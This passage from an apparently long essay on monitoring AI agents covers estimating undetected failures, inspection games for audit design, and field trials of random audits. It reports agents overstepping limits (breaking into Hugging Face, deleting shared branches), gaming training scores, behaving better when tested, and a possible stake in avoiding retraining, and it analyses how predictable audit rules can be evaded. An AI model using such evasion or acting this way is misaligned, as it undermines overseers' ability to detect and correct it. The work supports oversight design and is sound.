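$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.0019 - 0.001}{0.9 - 0.001} \approx 0.1\%$$

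Dobi and colleagues estimate both error rates by having people check a random subset of the sample. They also found that the estimated prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. This gives some reason to doubt that employees' reports indicate how often agents misbehave.

### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

A count of failures doesn't show how many kinds remain undiscovered. Suppose that random audits have turned up 50 failures, and that reviewers sort them into types. Eight are the only example of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

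$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{8}{50} = 16\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of failures. To see why this works, take any one failure off the list and check whether the other 49 include its type. For eight of the 50, they don't, so a record of almost the same size would have met something new 16% of the time. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method in connection with their work on German naval codes in the Second World War.

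The 16% is the chance that the next failure, not the next run, will be of a new type. If one run in 1,000 is a failure, the chance that the next run reveals a new type is about 0.016%.

Fifty failures are also very few for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that holds for any mix of types, but with 50 observations it ensures, at 95% confidence, only that the estimate is within 74 percentage points of the truth, which is too wide to be useful. Guaranteeing an error within five points would take about 10,000 failures. With 50, typical errors are much smaller than the worst case, perhaps around 15 points, so a team can still use the estimate to judge whether new types are common or fairly rare.

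The estimate depends on how finely reviewers divide the types. If they treat deleting a branch and deleting a log as one type, fewer types will have a single example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) demonstrated this with data from wearable sensors. Splitting 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, tilt and intensity raised the estimate of how much the data covered poorly. A team should therefore keep its categories the same when comparing one quarter's estimate with the next.

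Software testers have used the method for years. A fuzzer is a program that feeds many generated inputs to other software to see whether it crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each path through the software as a species and each input as a captured animal. In one example, a fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or seven in a million. Twelve hours later, that chance had fallen below one in a million.

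This estimate is useful because it works before anyone has found a bug. An input that triggers an undiscovered crash counts as a new path, so the chance of a new crash is at most the chance of a new path.

An agent developer could do something similar by sorting all behaviour, not just failures, into types. If 3,000 random runs contained 45 behaviours that each occurred in only one run, the chance that the next run would show new behaviour would be at most about 1.5%. That is much weaker than the 0.1% from the rule of three, but it doesn't require reviewers to recognise failures. The method still misses unfamiliar failures that don't look like new behaviour. For example, an agent that copies an answer from a project's history might easily be grouped with agents that read the history for good reasons.

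Later work on fuzzing found that the estimates can be too high or too low. Many fuzzers change their inputs in response to what they have found. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that the standard estimators then substantially understate the remaining risk, and that an engineer might have to test for orders of magnitude longer than the estimates suggest. Monitoring teams adapt in a similar way when they use past finds to decide what to read. A Good-Turing estimate should therefore count only failures found in randomly sampled runs, with weights if some runs were more likely to be sampled.

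Overestimates occur when a single test turns up many new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth test reaches a long stretch of new code and brings the number of program parts seen only once to 1,021. The standard estimator divides that number by the 100 tests and gets 10.21, which can't be a probability. The paper's estimator instead counts the tests that contain anything seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real software, its median error was a fifth of the standard estimator's. If an agent does five things never seen before in a single run, an audit should likewise count that run once.

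### Comparing what two reviewers find

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two people who read the same runs can do the same with failures. Suppose that one finds 30 failures and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If that is also the share of all failures that the second reviewer finds, then 20 is 40% of the total:

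$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 20}{12} = 50$$

Together they found 38 different failures, so about 12 remain.

The estimate is right only if the reviewers find failures independently. Suppose that there are really 500 failures, 50 of them obvious and 450 so subtle that neither reviewer can see them. If the reviewers spot 60% and 40% of the obvious ones, they will find 30 and 20, with 12 in common, and again conclude that there are 50. The result would be the same with 5,000 subtle failures. For two reviewers with the same training and checklist, 50 is therefore better understood as a minimum. (If they specialise in different kinds of failure, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.)

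*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing because the captures aren't independent, and because it's often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. When two reviewers read the same transcripts, it's easier to tell whether they found the same problem, but their findings still aren't independent.

Replacing one reviewer with a random audit removes much of that problem, because random selection can't favour the places where the monitor looked. Suppose a monitor has found 30 confirmed failures, and a random audit of the same collection finds 20, including 12 that the monitor had flagged. The monitor's recall is then about 60%, and the total number of failures is about 50. The audit's readers may still overlook the same subtle failures as the monitor.

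### When failures are extremely rare

All of these methods need the sample to contain some failures, or enough reads to make their absence informative. Go back to the collection of 10 million runs with 10 bad ones. The chance that 3,000 random reads include any of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{3000} \approx 0.3\%$$

The team would have to read about 2.6 million runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. At 50 runs a week, that would take 1,000 years.

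Random audits are therefore good at finding unfamiliar failures that are fairly common. If one run in 100 contained strange notes to an imaginary reviewer, 3,000 reads would include about 30 cases, and even inattentive readers would probably notice one. A random audit is nearly useless for finding a handful of serious incidents unless the team can narrow down where to sample, and that again depends on someone's belief about where the trouble is. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 3,000 would have had a 12% chance of including at least one of the six. If the same six had been spread across 10 million runs, the chance would have been 0.2%.

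AI reviewers could read the 2.6 million runs. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human review. With 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an AI reviewer would find two or three of the bad runs on average, along with about 2,600 false alarms. People could check those in a year at 50 a week, and a second AI stage could shorten the list. But AI review of the sample would have the same weaknesses as any other AI monitor, including low recall for failures the AI doesn't understand.

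Researchers have recently found ways to estimate much rarer failures from far fewer runs, as long as somebody can specify the failure. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, a small open model had to write code that compares two passwords. The code should take the same time whatever the passwords are, because timing differences can help an attacker guess them. After the researchers trained the model to write the safe version, 2,000 attempts typically produced no failures. Directly measuring the failure rates before and after training took a few hundred thousand attempts.

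Their method makes the failure common, measures it there and works backwards. For each token, it compares the probability under the original model, $p_M$, with the probability after safety training, $p_N$, and builds a family of artificial models:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_M + \alpha\,(\log p_M - \log p_N) - \log Z_\alpha$$

The last term makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the safety-trained model, and 0 gives the original. Positive values move the model past the original, in the opposite direction from the safety training, so it fails more often. At $\alpha = 4.5$, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%. The researchers use the token probabilities of those 124 failures to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with $\alpha$. If lowering $\alpha$ by 1 cut the rate to a fifth each time, for example, going from 4.5 to −1 would reduce it from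 12% to about one in 58,000.

This assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line all the way down, which isn't guaranteed. Still, when Reichherzer and colleagues tested 41 cases with rates as low as about one in 100,000, 37 of their estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Each estimate needed at most about 1,000 labelled attempts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a related method that retrains the model to make the event more likely and doesn't need an observed failure to start from.

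Both methods estimate how often a failure occurs for a given prompt. A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, and a few of them may carry most of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the probability of a bad response to each prompt in a test set, even when the model hadn't given one. They fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. With 900 prompts, their forecasts of misuse risk for 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise combines efficient estimates for single prompts with a statistical forecast for unseen ones.

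A company could use these methods to estimate how often known kinds of failure occur, such as attempts to leave a sandbox, without waiting for them to turn up in an audit. The methods can't find a kind of failure that nobody has described, because each method needs a definition of the bad output first. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts come from the same mix as prompts in real use. Their forecasts would be too low for a model that behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it.

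## Unpredictable inspection of an agent that may adapt

Random audits give fair estimates only if agents behave the same way whether or not anyone audits them. An agent with access to the audit rule might behave differently. For example, if a company reads only its 50 highest-scoring runs each week, an agent that can keep its score low can predict that nobody will read its run.

Hospitals have a similar problem when monitoring their own staff. On a typical workday at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, people open patient records about 1.8 million times and the software raises more than 30,000 alerts, according to Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Get Your Workload in Order*. One kind of alert is raised when an employee views the record of someone with the same surname. Privacy officers can investigate only a small share of the alerts. According to Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017)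 in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, attackers can often work out which alerts are investigated first and then choose attacks that trigger lower-priority ones.

Inspecting at random works better than keeping the inspection rule secret, which is a weak defence because people leak rules and attackers can infer them. Employees may all know that reviewers check one in ten record accesses, but not know which ones.

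### When a violation stops paying

Suppose an agent gains $g$ from a violation if nobody catches it, and loses $p$ if somebody does. An auditor reads each run with probability $q$ and has a recall of $r$. The chance of catching a violation is then $qr$, and the agent's expected payoff is

$$(1 - qr)\,g - qr\,p$$

Complying pays zero, so a violation does not pay when

$$qr \ge \frac{g}{g+p}$$

If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 9, the right-hand side is 1/10. A reviewer who recognises every violation has to read 10% of runs, and one who recognises half of them has to read 20%. If the reviewer recognises fewer than 10% of violations, even reading every run would not be enough.

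False alarms raise the requirement, because they also punish agents that comply. If the auditor wrongly convicts a share $f$ of the harmless runs it reads, complying has an expected cost of $qfp$, and the condition becomes

$$q \ge \frac{g}{r(g+p) - fp}$$

With a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, the auditor has to read 22% of runs, compared with 20% if there were no false positives. If the false positive rate were also 50%, no audit rate would work, because the agent would be as likely to be penalised for good behaviour as for bad.

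Recall should also count only violations that the auditor recognises soon enough. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time" to the problem, the longest a violation can go undetected before the inspections have failed. Anthropic's search in August 2026 found the break-in from January, but seven months is too late for most purposes.

### One review for two kinds of action

The deterrence condition covers one kind of violation. With several kinds, an agent can switch to whichever one the auditor neglects.

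Suppose a team has time to review only one of two actions. Misuse of the first would cause 9 units of damage and misuse of the second would cause 3, unless the team reviews that action and stops it. The agent knows the team's rule for choosing which action to review, and misuses whichever action has the higher expected damage.

| Rule | Expected loss if the agent misuses the first action | Expected loss if it misuses the second | Worst case |
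|---|---|---|---|
| Always review the first | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Review the first with probability 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The best probability $x$ makes the two losses equal, so that the agent gains nothing by switching:

$$9(1-x) = 3x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.75$$

Randomness alone doesn't help, since the coin toss does worse than the fixed rule. The odds have to reflect the stakes.

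The example also assumes perfect reviewers. If reviewers catch only 80% of the misuse in the actions they review, the best probability of reviewing the first action rises to 0.875 and the worst-case expected harm rises to 2.7. If they catch two-thirds or less, the team should review the first action every time, because misusing it causes an expected harm of at least 3 even when it is always reviewed. A team with poor reviewers therefore has less to gain from unpredictability.

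### Inspection games

The theory of inspection games grew out of arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events. Under a ban on nuclear tests, for example, each recorded tremor could be an earthquake or a bomb. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that followed, including applications to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

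In Dresher's game, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. Suppose an inspector can check one of an agent's ten runs, and a violation gains the agent 1 if it is missed and loses it 9 if it is caught. If the agent can't tell whether the inspection has happened, the inspector can give each run a 10% chance of being checked, and a violation has no expected gain. If the agent can tell, it can wait for the inspection and then violate in any remaining runs without being caught.

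von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of this game. Applied here, the solution has the inspector visit each of the first nine runs with probability 1/19 and save the visit for the last run with probability 10/19. The agent still comes out ahead, with an expected payoff of 9/19, or about 0.47. The same amount of inspection that would have deterred it no longer does, only because it can see when the inspector has finished.

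One remedy is to give every run an independent 10% chance of inspection. Past inspections then don't help an agent predict the next one, but the number of inspections varies. Ten runs would get none about 35% of the time and three or more about 7% of the time. A company could also hide its reviews from the agents, but that may be hard. The agents that broke into Hugging Face shared notes on a message board, and a similar group could compare which runs had drawn a response.

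An inspector also has to decide whether to spread effort or concentrate it. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* compares two ways of dividing effort between two inspected parties. Suppose a reviewer has two hours for two runs. If the reviewer would find 20% of violations in one hour on a run and 60% in two, it is better to pick a run at random and spend both hours on it. Each agent then faces a 30% chance of detection, compared with 20% if the reviewer splits the time equally. But if the reviewer would find 50% in one hour and 60% in two, splitting the time is better, because each agent faces a 50% chance of detection instead of 30%. Long agent runs may often resemble the first case, because a reviewer has to understand the task before noticing anything wrong.

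### Why announcing the rule helps

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) analyses an inspector who can publish the probability of an inspection, and von Stengel shows why publishing it helps the inspector.

Suppose a developer loses 1 by running an audit, another 5 by repairing a violation that the audit catches, and 20 from a violation that nobody catches. The agent again gains 1 or loses 9.

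| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Developer audits | Developer −1, agent 0 | Developer −6, agent −9 |
| Developer doesn't audit | Developer 0, agent 0 | Developer −20, agent +1 |

Without a binding rule, there is no stable arrangement in which the agent always complies. If it did, the developer would save money by stopping the audits, and violations would pay again. The two sides settle into a mixture instead. The developer audits 10% of the time, which leaves the agent indifferent. The agent violates at the rate $v$ that leaves the developer indifferent between auditing and not auditing:

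$$1 + 5v = 20v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{1}{15}$$

The developer loses an average of 1.33 per run. If it can instead commit to auditing slightly more than 10% of runs, the agent does best by always complying, and the developer's average loss drops to about 0.1. The audit rate hardly changes, so most of the reduction comes from the agent's confidence that the audits will continue.

The effect of a harsher penalty depends on whether the developer commits to an audit rate. Without a commitment, a higher fine lowers the rate of inspection but not the rate of violations, a result by Tsebelis that Spengler (2012) summarises. In the example, raising the penalty from 9 to 19 would cut audits from 10% to 5%, but the agent would still violate once in 15 runs, because that rate depends only on the developer's costs. A developer that had committed could also halve its audits, and the agent would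 still never violate.

Companies find it hard to stay committed to an audit rule because, when the rule works, the audits find nothing, and after a year of clean results someone will propose cutting them. If the company agrees, it returns to the uncommitted game without noticing.

The deterrence condition sets a minimum, so a company can commit to reading at least a certain share of runs and still read more after a warning.

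### Paying to check a report

Economists came to study random audits through their work on contracts. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a setting where each person knows their own income and anyone else has to pay to verify it. If a lender must either always or never check a given report, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the books only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay.

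Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987) and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) allowed the checks to be random. A lender then doesn't have to inspect every claim of hardship, because a high enough chance of inspection keeps borrowers honest at a lower cost. In Border and Sobel's model, people who report more wealth face fewer audits, since nobody gains by exaggerating what they can pay. Both pairs also found that rewarding people whose reports pass an audit can be worthwhile.

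An AI agent's closing report is a similar kind of claim. Suppose an agent reports success in 900 of 1,000 runs and admits failure in the other 100. If it gains 1 from a false report of success and loses 9 when exposed, a perfect auditor could deter false reports by checking 90 of the reported successes instead of all 900. The admissions need much less checking for deterrence, unless the agent has a reason to pretend that it failed. Rewarding honest reports that pass an audit could replace part of the penalty, which would be useful if large penalties also do damage.

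This logic again requires the inspector to commit to checks in advance. If every report is honest, checking one after it arrives wastes money, but the reports stay honest only because the reporter expects that they may be checked.

### Choosing the punishment along with the audits

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an auditor who sets the punishment as well as the audit probabilities. Its example is a hospital checking for employees who snoop in medical records. Punishment also harms the hospital, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace.

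A simplified version shows the trade. Say that auditing every run would cost 100 and each unit of penalty costs 1. With a gain of 1 and a perfect auditor, the audit rate has to be at least $1/(1+p)$, so the total cost is

$$\frac{100}{1+p} + p$$

The total is lowest, at 19, when the penalty is 9 and the auditor reads 10% of runs. It rises to 24 with a penalty of 4, which requires reading 20% of runs, or a penalty of 19, which requires reading 5%.

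The calculation gets difficult with many targets because it multiplies the audit probabilities by the punishment, so standard linear methods no longer apply. Blocki and colleagues consider each target in turn as the one the attacker would choose. They break each case into smaller problems and reduce each problem to finding the roots of a polynomial in one variable. Their algorithm runs in a reasonable time and gets as close to the best policy as the user wants, but they did not test it on data.

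*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, each of whom can check only some of the possible violations, and allows a different punishment for each target. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many different agents at once and compares audit probabilities to road tolls, which redirect traffic by making some routes less attractive. Its model covers strategic agents in general and is not specific to AI.

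### Shuffling the alert queue

Laszka and colleagues' model is closer to what a monitoring team does. Alerts come in several types, and the defender reviews one type at a time until the budget runs out. Suppose there are two types, with 100 alerts each, and time for 100 reviews. A defender who always starts with the first type never reaches the second. If the defender picks the starting type by coin toss, each alert has a 50% chance of review.

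The defender's policy assigns a probability to each possible order of the types, and the attacker responds with the attack that does best against those probabilities. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Even seven types have 5,040 possible orders. Laszka and colleagues therefore start with a few orders and compute the best probabilities for those. They then build a new order one type at a time, each time choosing the type that helps most, and add the finished order to the set. They repeat this until a new order no longer helps.

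In 50 randomly generated cases with seven alert types, the shortcut took under 17 seconds on average, while the exact solution took more than nine minutes, and the defender's expected losses were nearly the same. The shortcut also came very close to the best policy on five weekdays of data from Vanderbilt, but the researchers had to limit that test to three departments and 12 patients to compute the exact answer. They compared the shortcut only with the best random policy, so their results don't show how much either improves on a fixed order.

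Yan and colleagues made that comparison. They also capped reviews for each alert type so that one noisy type couldn't use up the budget. In a small artificial test with about 19 alerts a day and ten reviews, the best policy capped each of the four types at three reviews. It started with the type most valuable to attackers 53% of the time and with the least valuable type, which was also the most common, 47% of the time. Their search for good caps came within about 1% of the best possible result after trying 2.5% of the combinations.

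The next test used 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's records, with about 420 alerts a day of seven types. An auditor who started with the types where a violation would be worth most to the attacker, and reviewed as many of each as possible, did very badly because a simulated attacker could see which types the auditor would never reach. Choosing the order at random was also much worse than the optimised policy. Once the auditor could review 90 alerts a day, under a quarter of the total, the optimised policy reduced the auditor's loss to zero because no simulated attacker found a violation worthwhile. A test on 1,000 credit applications gave a similar pattern.

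The comparison with a fixed ranking is convincing because a fixed ranking fails for a simple and general reason. The figure of 90 reviews is less convincing. Yan and colleagues set the smallest gain from a violation at 10, the penalty at 15 and the cost of an attempt at 1, so deterring that violation requires a detection chance of (10 − 1)/(10 + 15), or 36%. The same calculation for all seven types gives about 180 reviews on an average day. Variation in the number of alerts lowers this requirement somewhat, and the 50 employees in the sample may not have been able to trigger every type, but the figure of 90 probably wouldn't apply to the whole hospital.

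Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these payoffs ad hoc. They also assume that every attacker is perfectly rational, knows the policy and attacks once, and that the attacker's gain equals the auditor's loss. Although the records were real, the attackers' behavior was calculated, and neither study measured whether actual employees snooped less.

Reviewers of any alert queue should also read the alerts within each type in random order, as Laszka and colleagues note in a footnote. If reviewers always start with the oldest alerts, an attacker can act late in the day, after the reviewers have run out of time.

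### What an AI agent stands to lose

For a hospital employee, the penalty might be a fine or the loss of a job. It is less obvious what $p$ is for an AI agent.

In training, the penalty for cheating can be a low score. Many models learn by trying tasks and receiving scores, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If undetected cheating scores 1, detected cheating scores −9 and honest failure scores 0, then cheating scores $1 - 10qr$ on average, where $qr$ is the fraction of cheating the auditor catches. Training should discourage cheating once that fraction exceeds 10%. The model doesn't need to know about the audits or fear the penalty, because the training algorithm changes its behaviour directly.

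Recall can vary between kinds of cheating, however. Suppose the auditor reads 20% of training runs and recognises 90% of crude cheating but only 5% of subtle cheating. Crude cheating then scores −0.8 on average and subtle cheating scores 0.9. The audits would remove crude cheating but leave subtle cheating rewarded, which could make later monitoring harder. A developer that punishes what its audits find should therefore keep some detectors out of training and use them only to check the result.

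After training, it is less clear that the agent faces a penalty. A company can end the session, undo the work, restrict the model's access or retrain it, but whether the agent loses anything depends on its goals. An agent that only wants to finish its current task may lose nothing if someone finds the violation a week later. If $p$ is zero, the condition requires $qr$ to be at least 1, so only certain detection would deter the agent. An agent that wanted to avoid retraining would have more to lose, but developers can't directly observe that preference and would presumably rather the agent didn't have it.

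The agent also has to take the audit rule into account. The notes to an imaginary reviewer that Anthropic found suggest that models sometimes consider who might read their work, but they don't show that models weigh the odds of an audit. Nobody appears to have measured how an AI agent's rate of violations changes as its chance of an audit rises, although a developer could test this with harmless violations in a test environment.

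The offender may also move first. Avenhaus and colleagues set aside such games, arguing that nobody can credibly commit to breaking a rule. *Commitment versus Flexibility* disputes this and studies an enforcer that chooses its strategy after seeing what the offender has done. A deployed model with fixed weights is in some ways like an offender that has already moved. Its tendencies won't change until the next round of training, so the developer can study them and redirect audits. Unpredictable inspection matters less against such a model, unless the model can work out the audit rule from its surroundings and adjust its behavior within a run.

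### Runs that raise no alert

In both alert models, an attack that triggers no alert always succeeds, whatever order the alerts are reviewed in. Unanticipated failures will often trigger no alert either. To have some chance of detecting them, a company has to treat runs without an alert as another alert type and reserve part of its inspection budget for those runs.

The chance that a random audit catches a given violation will be tiny on a large platform. If Anthropic's reviewers chose five of the 50 transcripts they read each week at random from 50 million, each transcript would have a one in ten million chance of being picked. Even if reviewers recognized every violation they read, the penalty would have to be about ten million times the gain to deter one. Random human audits of everyday traffic are therefore useful for measurement but can't plausibly deter misbehavior.

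Reviewers can read a larger share of runs when they sample only from a small, dangerous group. If only 500 runs in a week can change a live database, reading 50 of them at random gives each run a 10% chance of being inspected. That is just enough to deter misbehavior when the penalty is nine times the gain and reviewers miss nothing in the runs they read.

AI reviewers can read every run, which raises $q$ to 1 and leaves detection limited only by recall. But a single AI monitor is a fixed rule, so an agent whose behaviour it doesn't recognise will get past it every time. Changing what the monitor reads may only change which failures it misses, as happened when Anthropic removed the models' reasoning from its offline monitor's input. A developer that can afford to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning should do so, since that catches more failures than choosing between the two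 versions at random. If it can afford only one version per run, choosing at random would give both kinds of failure some chance of detection.

### Accidents

Deterrence works only on agents that respond to incentives. The agent that deleted branches on a shared server was trying to do what it had been asked, so no audit rate or penalty would have deterred it. Reviewers can still find accidents like this and repair the damage, and a developer can train the next model to be more careful.

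The best way to inspect for accidents can also differ from the best way to inspect an agent that adapts. In the earlier example, two actions have possible losses of 9 and 3. If exactly one of them goes wrong by accident, each with probability one half, always reviewing the first action leaves an expected loss of 1.5, because only the second can do damage. Reviewing the first with probability 0.75 and the second otherwise leaves 2.25.

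| | Always review the first | Review the first with probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the worst action, given the rule | 3 | 2.25 |
| One action fails by accident | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The random rule does 0.75 worse against accidents and 0.75 better against an adaptive agent, so in this example it is worth using only if the team thinks a failure is more likely to come from an agent exploiting the rule than from an accident. Most agent failures that developers have described look more like overreach and misunderstanding than a calculated response to an audit rule. On that evidence, a team should still mostly read the runs that seem most likely to do harm. Unpredictable inspection is easier to justify in training, where the algorithm will find whatever the auditor neglects, and for the few actions whose misuse would do great harm.

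## What trials of targeted and random audits found

Research on inspection games is mostly theory and simulation, but governments have tested audits on real factories, workplaces and officials. Several of their programmes chose which places to inspect by lottery, which lets researchers compare those places with similar ones that inspectors didn't visit.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat limits factory pollution, and its pollution control board sends inspectors to take air and water samples. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the board on 960 plants. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for half the plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and left inspections of the other half unchanged. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from.

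Doubling the number of inspections hardly improved compliance. In a supplementary analysis by Duflo and colleagues, the share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose from 60% by about 2.5 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error. The extra visits may have gone to the wrong plants, since inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them than on the visits the board chose.

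To estimate what the board's own choices were worth, the researchers built a model of how plants respond. A plant $j$ runs its pollution equipment only if the cost is lower than the penalties it expects to avoid:

$$c_j < I_j \times \big[V(P_j) - V(P_j^*)\big]$$

Here $c_j$ is the cost and $I_j$ is the number of inspections the plant expects. The bracket is the reduction in the expected penalty per inspection when the plant runs the equipment, which lowers its pollution from $P_j$ to $P_j^*$.

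Suppose a board can make ten inspections a year across ten plants, and running the equipment costs each plant 300. One plant is so dirty that the equipment would save it 100 in penalties per inspection, while each of the others would save 10. If every plant gets one inspection, none of them runs its equipment, but if the dirty plant gets four, it runs its equipment because doing so saves it 400 in penalties.

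In practice, the board also concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations with the model, inspections that the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

No group of plants in the experiment had only random inspections, so the factor of three depends on the model. One of the model's estimates, the effect of running the equipment, changes a lot if the researchers assume that the board targets its visits as well as it can. The finding about extreme violators does not depend on that assumption, and it also supports the inspectors' judgement.

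The board managed this with very little information. It could observe only about 2% of the variation in pollution that the plant characteristics in the model don't explain. A monitor's suspicion score could likewise be well worth following even if it provided little information about most runs.

### A lottery for workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a programme from 1999 to 2014 that inspected workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it made one list of the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates and a second list of about 7,000 with the next highest. When a local office lacked the staff to inspect a whole list, software chose a random subset to inspect.

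In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this lottery as an experiment. They compared 6,977 cases in which the software had picked a workplace with 9,164 in which it hadn't, and estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% drop.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, gives a smaller estimate. Under the analysis plan that the researchers had fixed in advance, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries over four years, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The estimates differ partly because many workplaces that the lottery passed over were inspected later. According to Johnson and colleagues, inspectors had reached 28% of them by the end of the fourth year, compared with 78% of those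 the lottery picked. Only the larger estimate adjusts for this. The inspections probably prevented injuries, but the number is uncertain.

OSHA based its lists on two-year-old injury rates. Johnson and colleagues trained models on half of the lottery sample and tested them on the other half. Sending inspectors where the models predicted an inspection would prevent the most injuries would have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's lists did. Sending them where the models predicted the most injuries would have averted nearly as many. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), their summary for general readers, puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, with no increase in the inspection budget.

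These are predictions about what OSHA could have done, and no inspector followed the new rules in the study. They are more believable because the models did about as well when they were trained only on the lists up to 2006 and then used to choose workplaces from later lists, as a regulator would have to do.

The random inspections made the better targeting possible. If OSHA had always visited the workplaces that looked worst, it would have been hard to tell whether an inspection had helped or an unusually bad year had ended. A monitoring team could use random audits in a similar way, to learn which features predict failure among runs that the current score ranks as harmless. The team's task would be harder than OSHA's in one respect, because nobody reports the failures in unread runs, whereas workplaces reported their injuries even if no inspector came.

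The OSHA data also contain a test of deterrence. Workplaces just above the cut-off for the first list were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. Among workplaces that the programme didn't select, later injuries were about the same on both sides of the cut-off, so the threat of inspection alone seems to have had no effect. But OSHA told workplaces that they were on the list only when an inspector arrived, so managers at unselected workplaces would not have known that their risk had risen and had no reason to react.

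### Certain audits in Indonesia and repeated ones in Brazil

Better evidence that the prospect of an audit changes behaviour comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the share of projects that government auditors checked from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. Olken measured missing spending by comparing the official accounts with engineers' independent estimates of what each road had cost to build.

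Encouraging villagers to take part in the monitoring had little effect on average. Olken found that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials accounted for three-quarters of spending. Villagers presumably notice when they don't get paid, while a road with too little stone can look fine. Users of AI agents may similarly be good at reporting failures that affect them directly and poor at reporting others.

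The experiment can't show how well random audits deter, because an audit is certain at a rate of 100%. It also can't show what a rate between 4% and 100% would achieve. If the benefit were proportional to the audit rate, going from 4% to 10% would reduce missing spending by only half a percentage point. But the deterrence condition predicts a sharp drop once the rate passes a threshold.

From 2003, Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery each month, audited their use of federal money and published the findings, according to EGAP's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is relative to the usual level of corruption, so it isn't comparable with Olken's eight percentage points.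 Their sample contained 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, so at least 292 of the audits were repeat visits.

In the model Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, most of the improvement came from officials expecting heavier penalties for corruption, other than losing an election. After an audit, officials seem to have seen legal punishment as a more realistic threat.

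Ferrali and Kim report less encouraging results in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, which looks at bureaucrats instead of politicians after the same Brazilian audits. The only short-run improvement was in managerial practices, and it lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call the limited effect surprising, because the audits do help remove corrupt politicians and the law allows severe penalties for bureaucrats too. Those penalties may not matter much to bureaucrats who don't expect anyone to impose them.

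### More audits or less predictable ones

It is tempting to cite all four programmes as evidence for random audits, because chance played a part in each of them. But chance mostly served to make the comparison fair:

| Programme | What differed between the groups | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Usual inspections, or about twice as many with the extra ones at random | More inspections |
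| OSHA | Whether the lottery picked the workplace | Receiving an inspection |
| Indonesia | Auditors check 4% or 100% of projects | More audits, up to certainty |
| Brazil | Whether the municipality had an earlier audit | Having been through an audit |

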